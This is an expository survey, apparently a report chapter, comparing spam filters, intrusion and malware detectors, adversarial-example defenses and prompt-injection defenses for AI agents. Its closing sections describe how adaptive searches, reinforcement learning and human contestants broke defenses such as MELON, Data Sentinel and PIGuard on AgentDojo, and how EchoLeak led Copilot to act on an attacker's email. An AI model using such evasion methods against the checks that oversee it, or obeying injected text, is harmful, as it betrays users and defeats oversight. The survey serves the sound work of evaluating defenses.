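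*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008), which repeated Pu and Webb's study, reports the original counts. Of 495 rules, 236 (48%) detected tricks that declined to zero or nearly so, which Pu and Webb called extinction. Another 64 (13%) showed co-existence, meaning that spammers were still using the trick at the end of the study even though filters checked for it. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated too much to fit either description. Pu and Webb inferred that filters had driven out some tricks, that others could survive detection, and that changes in the surrounding software might also matter.

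Irwin and Friedman classed 51% of the rules as extinct and 31% as co-existing in their own collection of 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. Their agreement with Pu and Webb on extinction is weaker support than it looks. Pu and Webb hadn't published their method for sorting the curves, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, and theirs also counts a rule as extinct if it hardly ever matched anything. Such a rule may have targeted a trick that never caught on, rather than one that a filter defeated.

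Guerra, Guedes and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009. They then compared how common each trick was before and after the release of a version with a rule against it.

| What the rule looks for | Share of spam before the release | Share after |
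|---|---|---|
| A faulty message ID that imitates Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| An invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| A subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| A sending computer that gives no domain when it introduces itself | 3% | 9% |

The tricks that disappeared are mostly careless mistakes, which a spammer can easily correct. But half of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving server, which is harder to change for someone who sends through hijacked computers. A sign can also last because few spammers know about it. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a public rule that matched a particular format in the markers between parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. The author chose it to show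 that some rules last a long time after publication, so it isn't typical.

Even when spammers stopped using a trick, filters may not have been the reason. In one of Pu and Webb's examples, spammers used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to split a word like "free" into fragments that a filter wouldn't recognize but that looked normal to the reader. Pu and Webb attributed the trick's decline to filters. Guerra and colleagues agree, citing the rules SpamAssassin added against it in 2004. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so these rules can't have started it, although other filters may have. Spammers may also have dropped the trick because legitimate senders have no need to split words this way, which makes it good evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming had predicted in 2003 that spam would become simpler and use fewer tricks. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004),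 he wrote that this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected.

The rule set as a whole became outdated faster than its best individual rules. For each message, Guerra and colleagues checked which of the six filter versions had the most matching rules. The version released in January 2007 had the most for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, which its developers had been able to study, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. This suggests that spammers changed their methods within months of the release. The filter didn't necessarily miss the other messages, since a message can match fewer rules and still score as spam.

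Old spam did not go away, either. In 2010, the latest version of SpamAssassin was best at recognizing about 60% of spam messages, and older versions were best at recognizing the rest. Guerra and colleagues think that many spammers kept using old mailing software. Some may also have gone back to old tactics, because the spam that the 2007 version recognized best was increasing again after a newer version had replaced that one. SpamAssassin's developers regularly removed rules that no longer matched many messages, and the spam those rules had caught could then return.

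### What lowered the harm

The filtering company MessageLabs reported that spam grew from 40% of email in 2003 to 73% in 2004. Yet Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* found that in early 2005, 22% of American email users said spam had reduced their use of email, down from 29% a year earlier, and 67% said it made being online unpleasant, down from 77%. Some people had probably just got used to spam, but filters had also become good enough to keep most of it out of sight. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) found that most Bayesian filters leveled off at about one error per 1,000 messages. At that rate, someone who gets 50 spam messages a day would see one of them about every three weeks.

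Filters needed constant retraining to stay at that level, and users supplied much of the data for free. A person who sees a spam message can recognize it and report it with one click. Lowd and Meek's half a million Hotmail messages came from volunteers who labeled their mail.

Other measures do not depend on a message's wording. With sender authentication, the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and a key for checking the digital signatures on it (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that uses its name but fails these checks. Since February 2024, Gmail has required all three from anyone who sends it more than 5,000 messages a day. Authentication shows only which domain a message came from, so a spammer can register a new domain and pass every check, but the new domain has no good reputation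 and soon acquires a bad one.

Spammers also need to get paid. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) traced the payments using three months of spam data and more than 100 purchases from shops advertised in the spam. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software on offer. A spammer who loses a web address can buy another within minutes, but finding another bank that will process card payments for counterfeit pills is much harder. Closing spammers' bank accounts therefore does lasting damage to their business, even if every message reaches its recipient.

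None of this ended spam. Wang, Irani and Pu examined fifteen years of it in *Is Email Business Dying?* (2014) and concluded that it was becoming more changeable, not dying. Language models have since made it easy to vary messages. In 2025, the email security company Barracuda, working with academic researchers, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam Barracuda detected that April. The estimate comes from a classifier, which makes errors, and excludes spam that Barracuda's filters missed. A model can also write a convincing reply to each victim's public posts, an attack that was too expensive for most spammers in 2004, but it doesn't help spammers impersonate someone else's domain or find a bank.

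### Which kind of fix spam filtering has reached

For mass advertising, spam filtering has come close to a rate fix. Filters stop most spam, and operators can measure how much gets through. But that rate depends on which spammers are active that week, and many of them use old tools. A skilled attacker with, say, 60,000 test messages might get a larger share through. The rate also stays low only while someone keeps retraining the filter, so a vendor who reports it should include the date it was measured.

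Filters have produced many instance fixes and some family fixes, although the families sometimes came back when developers removed the rules. Sender authentication comes closest to a guaranteed fix, but it covers one narrow failure. If a bank publishes a strict policy and the receiving server enforces it, an outsider can't send mail from the bank's exact domain without stealing a key or getting control of an approved server. There is no comparable fix for determining whether a message is spam.

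### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

OpenAI has likened prompt injection to online scams, and spam is an encouraging precedent in some ways, since people still use email. But a 99% catch rate is much less useful for protecting an AI agent than for filtering spam. Dalvi and colleagues call letting one spam message through "a relatively insignificant event", and they treat it as at most a tenth as bad as blocking a legitimate message. Spammers need volume, so a filter that stops 99% of their messages removes roughly 99% of their income. An attacker who wants one company's files needs to succeed only once. If each injection has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

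A spam message that reaches the inbox must still persuade a person to buy something, whereas an AI agent may act on the text itself, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The measures that worked against spam outside the filter also don't work as well for agents. Closing merchant accounts doesn't stop an attacker who steals data, because the attacker doesn't need one. Sender authentication would not have stopped an attacker from sending the EchoLeak email from their own domain, and it does nothing about instructions in a web page or shared document.

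Agents may also give defenders fewer examples to learn from. When spam gets past a filter, the recipient can recognize it in the inbox and report it. After a successful injection, the user may see an ordinary answer and have no reason to report anything, so the operator can't add the attack to the next round of training.

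## How long malware and intrusion detectors lasted

Spammers who split the word "free" with HTML exploited a difference between the text a filter examined and the text the recipient saw. Intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for attacks, had a more serious version of the same weakness. Engineers eventually closed many of those gaps permanently, but nobody has permanently stopped spammers from evading filters by changing their wording.

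### When two machines reassemble the same packets differently

In the 1990s, most commercial intrusion detection systems looked for signatures, which are patterns that occur in known attacks. One such attack exploited a web server program called phf, so a monitor could search for the letters "phf" in requests such as `GET /cgi-bin/phf?`. But a request may be split into packets that arrive out of order, and the receiver uses a number on each packet to reassemble the text. A monitor that copies the packets as they pass has to do the same.

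Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the monitor and the target computer can reconstruct different text from the same traffic. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds packets that the monitor accepts and the target rejects. The monitor might then reassemble `GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetecttthisforme?` while the web server gets the request for phf. If the monitor instead rejects packets that the target accepts, it might be left with `GET /gin/f`, which doesn't match the signature either. Ptacek and Newsham call only this second case "evasion", although both attacks are evasion in the wider sense used so far. A stricter monitor prevents insertion but is more likely to drop a packet that the target will use.

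The monitor often can't predict from a packet what the target will do with it. Every packet carries a counter called time to live. Each router reduces the counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero. If the target is a few routers beyond the monitor, an attacker can set the counter so that a packet passes the monitor but expires before it reaches the target. The monitor would need a map of the network to detect this. Operating systems also differ in which data they keep when two pieces of a packet overlap but contain different data. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux kept the newer data in some positions, so the monitor would also need information about the target's operating system.

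Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems on the market by sending the phf request past them in many unusual forms. None of the four raised an alarm when the request arrived in fragments, smaller pieces that any receiving computer must be able to reassemble, so attackers could evade all four by fragmenting all their traffic. One system could reassemble fragments but couldn't search the resulting stream for patterns.

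Some of the other failures were ordinary bugs. RealSecure, for example, didn't verify checksums, the numbers used to detect damaged packets, so it accepted packets that the target would discard. Its developers could fix that by adding the check. But the time-to-live attack would still work against a monitor with no bugs, because the traffic doesn't contain the information the monitor needs.

### Removing the ambiguity

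Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered several ways to give the monitor that information. A site could run a detector on every computer, but it would lose the convenience of watching the whole network from a few points. It could keep a database of all its machines and routes, but the monitor would also need a model of how every operating system and application behaves. Or the monitor could follow every possible interpretation of the traffic at once. In their example, an attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions, so the target might receive any of 16 words, including "root", "nice" and "rice". Twenty such positions would give more than a million possibilities.

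Their own solution was a traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites incoming packets before they reach the monitor or the target. In the example, the normalizer can keep the first letter it receives for each position and overwrite any later one that disagrees, so both machines get "noct". It doesn't have to recognize "root" as the attack or predict which letter the target would choose, because the letters it passes on for each position always match. It also reassembles fragments before passing them on, and raises a low time-to-live counter so that the packet can cross the site's whole network.

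Normalization is much closer to a parameterized query than to a better spam filter. Handley and colleagues looked for the gaps systematically by going through the packet headers of the basic internet protocols field by field and asking how an attacker could exploit each value. They identified 73 normalizations and built 54 of them. They recommended applying every normalization they knew how to do correctly, even those for attacks that seemed very unlikely, because doing so could stop attacks nobody had thought of. Their program processed about 100,000 packets of ordinary traffic per second on a PC that cost less than $1,000.

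A working normalizer is a guaranteed fix for the ambiguities it removes, but it has drawbacks. Raising the time-to-live counter breaks traceroute, which engineers use to find network faults. Attackers can try to fill the normalizer's memory with fragments of packets they never complete. An attacker inside the site can also send ambiguous traffic outward, unless that side of the monitor has a normalizer too.

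Normalization could not resolve one kind of ambiguity. The internet's main protocol for reliable delivery lets a sender mark one character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. The normalizer has no access to those settings, so it can't determine which version the program will get. Handley and colleagues thought this was harmless in practice, because programs keep the same setting for a whole connection and the monitor can follow both readings.

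It is harder to say how far commercial products closed these gaps. According to a 2007 post on the IDS mailing list, some product tests included evasion, but the tests were proprietary, so outsiders could not easily judge the results.

A normalizer ensures that the monitor examines the same text as the target, but it doesn't change the signatures, so an attacker can still look for a harmful request that matches none of them. EchoLeak involved both problems. A developer could close the gap in Copilot's link rule by converting every link to a single notation before checking it, but this would not have helped the classifier, which received the full text of the attacker's email and still let it through.

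### Why learned anomaly detection was rarely used

A signature can only catch an attack that someone has already described. Researchers hoped to catch new attacks with anomaly detection, which trains a system on a network's normal traffic and flags whatever looks different. In the 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few sites used it after years of research.

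Part of their answer was that errors do more harm in intrusion detection. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a single missed attack can do great damage. On a network with 10 million connections a day, wrongly flagging one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding things that don't belong. Normal traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and from site to site, so much of what is unusual is harmless. Handley and colleagues had already found that legitimate traffic often contains overlapping fragments that disagree, or repeated packets with different contents, and they gave this as one reason not to raise an alarm at anything ambiguous. An anomaly detector reports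 only that traffic is unusual, so an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack, a new application or a misconfigured printer.

Most of these systems therefore failed before attackers needed to study them. Good laboratory results had been a poor predictor of whether a site could tolerate leaving the detector on.

### Signatures and viruses that rewrite themselves

Antivirus programs also used signatures, which worked well against exact copies of a virus. Virus writers responded with code that changes each time it spreads. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main part and varies the short routine that decrypts it. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own instructions, for example by reordering them or replacing some with equivalents, so each copy does the same thing with different code.

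In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) measured how well three commercial scanners coped with disguises like these. They took eight viruses that all three scanners recognized and produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each. Their program renamed variables, inserted useless instructions, reordered the code while adding jumps so that it still ran in the original order, or encoded parts of the virus, which the virus decoded when needed. The variants were as harmful as the originals. The table gives the share of variants each scanner missed for four of the viruses, averaged over the types of disguise. The figure in brackets is the size of the scanner's signature as a share of the virus.

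| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% (3%) | 12% (41%) | 75% (100%) |
| Melissa | 87% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 5% (23%) |
| Lucky2 | 85% (6%) | 100% (100%) | 53% (22%) |
| Yovp | 56% (7%) | 100% (100%) | 38% (20%) |

When a signature covered the whole virus, the scanner missed at least 75% of the variants. Such a signature is an instance fix. It is very unlikely to flag a harmless program, but almost any change to the virus defeats it. Shorter signatures usually caught more disguised variants, but with a higher risk of false alarms. They could still fail badly, as Norton's did on Lucky2, if the disguise changed the few lines they matched. Some scanners missed a virus after a capital letter was made lowercase, which doesn't affect how the program runs.

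Christodorescu and Jha worked out the signatures from the scanner's responses, without inside information. They encoded part of a virus so that the scanner couldn't read it, then checked whether the scanner still raised an alarm. If there was no alarm, the hidden part contained some of the signature. They could find each line of the signature quickly by repeatedly halving the hidden part. Finding a three-line signature in a 1,000-line virus takes on the order of 30 queries, far fewer than the thousands of test messages that good word attacks on spam filters needed. When they saved their paper with the extracted signatures included, the antivirus program on one author's computer identified that part of the document as a virus and quarantined it.

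The results show that detecting a virus in its original form was poor evidence that a scanner would detect the virus's relatives, though eight viruses, all written in Visual Basic, are too small a sample to show which scanner was best overall. Yet certification laboratories mainly tested whether scanners detected viruses in their original form. They required a scanner to catch every virus on the WildList, a regularly updated list of viruses known to be spreading, and at least 90% of a collection of others. These tests were static, and a vendor could pass them by writing one narrow signature for each listed virus.

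Vendors didn't always deal with a disguise after it was published. SkiifGeek describes in *Old Malware Tricks Still Defeat Most AV Scanners* how Didier Stevens got Internet Explorer malware past most scanners by padding it with null bytes. A year later, Stevens retested his original samples and found that detection had improved only a little. The best scanners recognized the padded files only as generic malware.

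### How a random test flatters a malware detector

Detectors that learn from examples don't depend on one exact sequence of code, so they seemed likely to last longer. By the late 2010s, published detectors for Android malware reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the detectors.

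Researchers often test detectors with tenfold cross-validation. They divide their collection at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used as the test. If the collection covers three years, the detector trains on apps from all three. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training data will probably include a relative of nearly every malicious app in the test. Sometimes that relative appeared later than the app being tested, so a detector in real use could not have trained on it.

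Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, close to most estimates of the share in circulation. The researchers tested two well-known detectors in several ways. DREBIN uses features extracted from an app without running it, and MaMaDroid uses the calls between an app's functions.

| Training and test apps | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
|---|---|---|
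| Divided at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row is misleading because a detector can score well by learning to tell an app's age. If the legitimate apps are newer than the malicious ones, the detector can separate them by their use of newer Android functions.

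A detector's F1 score also depends on the proportion of malware in the test. For example, a detector might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 2% of legitimate apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and two false ones, for an F1 of 0.89. The highest published score for MaMaDroid came from a collection that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware from 10% to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid's score on the apps from 2015 and 2016 rose from 0.32 to 0.96.

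### Area under time

A detector that works for three months and then fails needs different treatment from one that is mediocre throughout. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each month and plotted the scores over time. To compare detectors by a single number, they defined area under time (AUT):

AUT(*f*, *N*) = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2

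Here *f*(*k*) is the chosen score, such as F1, in month *k*, and *N* is the number of months. The formula averages each pair of neighboring months and then averages the results. If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 over four months, the pair averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, and the AUT is about 0.62. A detector that never makes a mistake has an AUT of 1.

Over the 24 months of 2015 and 2016, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid had 0.32, and a neural network that used the same features as DREBIN had 0.64. DREBIN did better than the neural network in the first few months, but its performance fell faster. The two had scored about the same on the random test. MaMaDroid had the highest score of the three in the original papers but the lowest AUT.

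AUT doesn't show the order of the scores. A detector with an F1 of 0.6 every month has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3. An operator deciding when to retrain therefore needs the monthly scores, but these can be noisy. All three detectors' scores dropped in the last three months of 2016, but Pendlebury and colleagues partly attribute this to the smaller number of apps from those months.

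The test left out some apps that were presumably among the hardest to classify, which may also have made it easier than real use. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as legitimate if none did. They excluded the apps in between, about 13% of the larger collection they drew on.

Nobody retrained these detectors during the two years, whereas commercial vendors update theirs constantly. The scores therefore measure how fast a detector gets worse without updates, not how well antivirus products worked in 2016. But the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

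### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that a learned detector can fail quickly, even without aging. They studied how CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product whose main selling point was a trained classifier that needed no signatures, scored files. They found that it gave much safer scores to files resembling a certain popular game. In a variant of the good word attack on spam filters, they copied text from the game's program and added it to the end of malicious files. The computer never ran the added text, so the malware worked as before, but the classifier now usually rated it as safe.

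CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, published a vulnerability note about it (VU#489481). The note reported that it worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested and listed products from before July 21, 2019, as affected. Customers therefore had a date to check, whereas the CVE record for Proofpoint's classifier lists no repaired version.

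Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, disputed that the bypass was universal and said it affected only one of the product's protections. Within days, the company had changed the scoring on its own servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. It said it added checks for tampering with the features the classifier reads, improved the classifier's ability to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

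These changes went further than retraining on the reported files would have. Removing a feature amounts to a guaranteed fix for that feature, because an attacker gains nothing by changing something the classifier no longer uses, whichever game or program the added text comes from. But the classifier still relied on other features, and attackers could look for ones that were nearly as easy to change. To show that the whole family of attacks had stopped working, Cylance would have needed to report tests by people who knew about the repair and tried text from many other legitimate programs. Its announcement only described the changes, which supports an instance fix and makes a family fix plausible but leaves open whether close variants still worked.

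### Telling drift from evasion

A falling score doesn't show why a detector is getting worse. In the TESSERACT data, new malware families appeared, legitimate developers adopted new Android functions, and some malware authors probably changed their apps because antivirus programs had caught the old ones. All three changes count as drift, but only the last is deliberate evasion. The dataset records when each app appeared but not why its author wrote it that way.

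Christodorescu and Jha's method isolates evasion because it changes the malware's appearance but not its behavior. An operator can combine the two approaches by testing one fixed version of a detector on two sets of files. One set contains last year's malware in new disguises, and the other contains unmodified malware and legitimate apps from this year. If the detector fails mainly on the first set, it depends on details that attackers can easily change. If it fails only on the second, the more likely explanation is that software has changed since the detector was built. More false alarms on legitimate apps also suggest ordinary drift, because their developers usually have no reason to evade or trigger the detector.

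The distinction affects what a vendor can promise. Ordinary drift doesn't depend on anyone studying a particular detector, so past decay is some guide to future decay. If a detector's F1 has been falling by about 0.05 a month, its operator can decide how often to retrain it and estimate the cost. The forecast can still be wrong, for example if a new version of Android changes how most apps work.

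Past decay is a much weaker guide to evasion, which can begin on any day that someone finds a weakness. CylancePROTECT already rated files as safer when they contained the game's text before Skylight Cyber looked for the flaw, and a monthly chart of its scores on ordinary malware might not have shown any sign of it. If the product had recognized all the tested files before the researchers changed them, its catch rate on those files fell from 100% to about 15% as soon as they added the text, although neither the malware's behavior nor the detector had changed.

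A high AUT can therefore support a claim of a rate fix against the malware likely to circulate in the coming months, provided the test reflects the mix of files in real use, but not against an attacker who has the product and time to experiment with it. Most malware in a historical collection comes from people who were trying to get past whatever their victims had installed. Few of them would have had reason to study a research detector like DREBIN, so its scores from 2015 and 2016 mostly predate any serious attempt to defeat it.

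## Defenses of machine-learning models that adaptive attackers broke

Researchers can study and attack a defense without waiting for criminals to take an interest in it. They have done this to dozens of published defenses, first for image classifiers and later for language models, and have broken nearly all of them.

### What static and adaptive tests measure

A static test measures how often a fixed set of attacks works, while an adaptive test measures how often an attacker who reacts to the defense can find an attack that works. If the attacker's goal is to make an AI agent send a certain email, a static test might use one prepared text. An adaptive test might allow 800 texts, each written in light of how the earlier ones did, and count a success if any of them works. The same defense can therefore do very well on the static test and very badly on the adaptive one, and both results can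 be correct.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the same defenses against attackers who didn't know about them and attackers who did. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would still label it correctly but a classifier gets it wrong. One defense trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put such images in an extra, eleventh category. To simulate an attacker unaware of the defense, Carlini and Wagner prepared images against the original classifier, and the defended classifier flagged 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack program directly on the defended classifier. It succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were on average only about 10% larger than before.

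Attack programs of this kind use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In a common version, each step is

next image = P [ current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss) ]

The loss is a number that is high when the classifier is wrong, α is the step size, and P pulls the image back if it moves too far from the original. To evade a detector as well, the attacker uses a loss that is high only when the classifier is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. Most of the work in adapting an attack to a new defense is choosing a suitable loss.

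### Three rounds of broken image defenses

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because the developers had tested them with weak attacks.

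Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which keep the attacker from getting a useful gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. For example, a defense might use an operation that has no gradient to clean up each image before classifying it. But the cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient at the cleaned image and apply it to the original as if the cleaning step did nothing. If a defense alters images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

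They also listed signs that a gradient is misleading. One is that the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the image with a different one, so the fault must be in the attack.

By 2020, developers of nearly all new defenses were running adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas, and cut each one's accuracy well below what its developers had claimed. The developers of almost all thirteen had run some sort of adaptive test, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr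 and colleagues sent the developers their results, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

A developer's own adaptive test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers can stop after a few attacks fail, while outsiders who want to break the defense have a reason to keep trying.

### Why Mądry's adversarial training held up

Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined did not obfuscate gradients, and both used adversarial training. The better of them came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by stating exactly which attacks the model should resist. For color photographs, the attacker could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If *S* is the set of all such changes, training looks for the network weights θ that achieve

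min over θ of the average, over training images *x* with labels *y*, of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *L* is the loss and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum trains the network against it. In practice, the program takes a batch of images, alters them with several gradient steps that raise the current network's loss, trains the network to label the altered images correctly, and repeats this with the next batch.

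Because the program calculates new attacks against the latest network, the network can't succeed just by learning to recognize old ones. The digit classifier with the eleventh category learned from images prepared in advance against an earlier classifier, so its training included no attempts to get past the defense itself.

Mądry and colleagues also claimed much less than other developers did. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, their best network labeled 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attack. That claim has held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with their own attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defenses, lists a network trained by this method at 44%, while four other defenses on the same list get 1.35% or less. Mądry and colleagues had experimental evidence, but no proof, that nobody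 would find much stronger attacks within *S*. For each of several images, they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points and never found a result much worse for the network than the others.

In April 2026, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard labeled 73.71% of test images correctly under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million synthetic images and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It mislabels about six of every 100 test images without any attack, and an attacker can make it mislabel about 20 more. A variant called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to it. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, invites outsiders to contribute such adapted attacks so that developers don't just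 tune their defenses to the standard set.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that existing methods would level off near 90% accuracy on attacked images, however much data and computing power developers used. They estimated from a small study that people would also score only about 90%, because some of the permitted changes make a picture look like something else. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target for this *S*. Even matching people would have taken about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

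Robust training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 robustly trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of identical design and found that the robust models were about eight percentage points less accurate on average. The protection also applies mainly to changes in *S*, and Athalye and colleagues note that it is only limited against changes measured in a different way.

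Adversarial training of this kind has achieved a partial rate fix against a precisely described attacker. A set like *S* is much harder to write down for language, because an attacker can change every word of an instruction and keep its meaning.

### Twelve defenses of language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Carlini and his coauthor Tramèr had helped break the image defenses. The team complained that researchers had forgotten the lessons of that work and were again testing defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense. The twelve defenses fall into four groups.

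| Group | Defenses | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text in the prompt tells the model what to follow. Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the outside content. |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks. |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text. |
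| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check relies on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. |

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues carried out this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks calculate which words to replace. They are unreliable for text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the researchers used them only on RPO.
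- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and a training program adjusts that model to make high-scoring attacks more likely. For each task, the model had 32 sessions of five tries.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after receiving the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10 that another model assigned. It keeps a varied pool of good attempts, so that it doesn't pursue only one idea. It had up to 800 tries per task.
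- Human attackers wrote texts by hand in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of tasks against RPO and on every task against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The method sometimes produced texts that scored well without achieving the attacker's goal, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

The attacks on the secret-knowledge defenses show most clearly how adapting to a defense helps an attacker. MELON runs an agent twice on the same outside content, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the content as the cause and raises an alarm. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search beat MELON on 76% of tasks when the attacker's instructions didn't describe the defense, and on 95% when they did. With the description, the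 search soon found injections that took effect only during the normal run. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the outside text. The attackers got past it by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it, so the model still repeated the key.

### Results on a shared benchmark

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent does office and travel tasks with tools such as email, and the attacker plants text in what the agent reads. One of the eight defenses, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a static attack and 96% with the search. The next table gives their results for the other seven defenses with two commercial models. The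 last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defense.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
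| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static test could not help choose a defense for GPT-5 Mini, because the attack failed every time even without a defense. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Setting a detector to block less might also weaken its protection.

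Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made the models no more robust. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may be partly luck, because they ran the search once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

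### People against the automated search

A contest offered $20,000 in prizes for attacks on selected AgentDojo scenarios, with ten models and five defenses. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defense was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each challenge.

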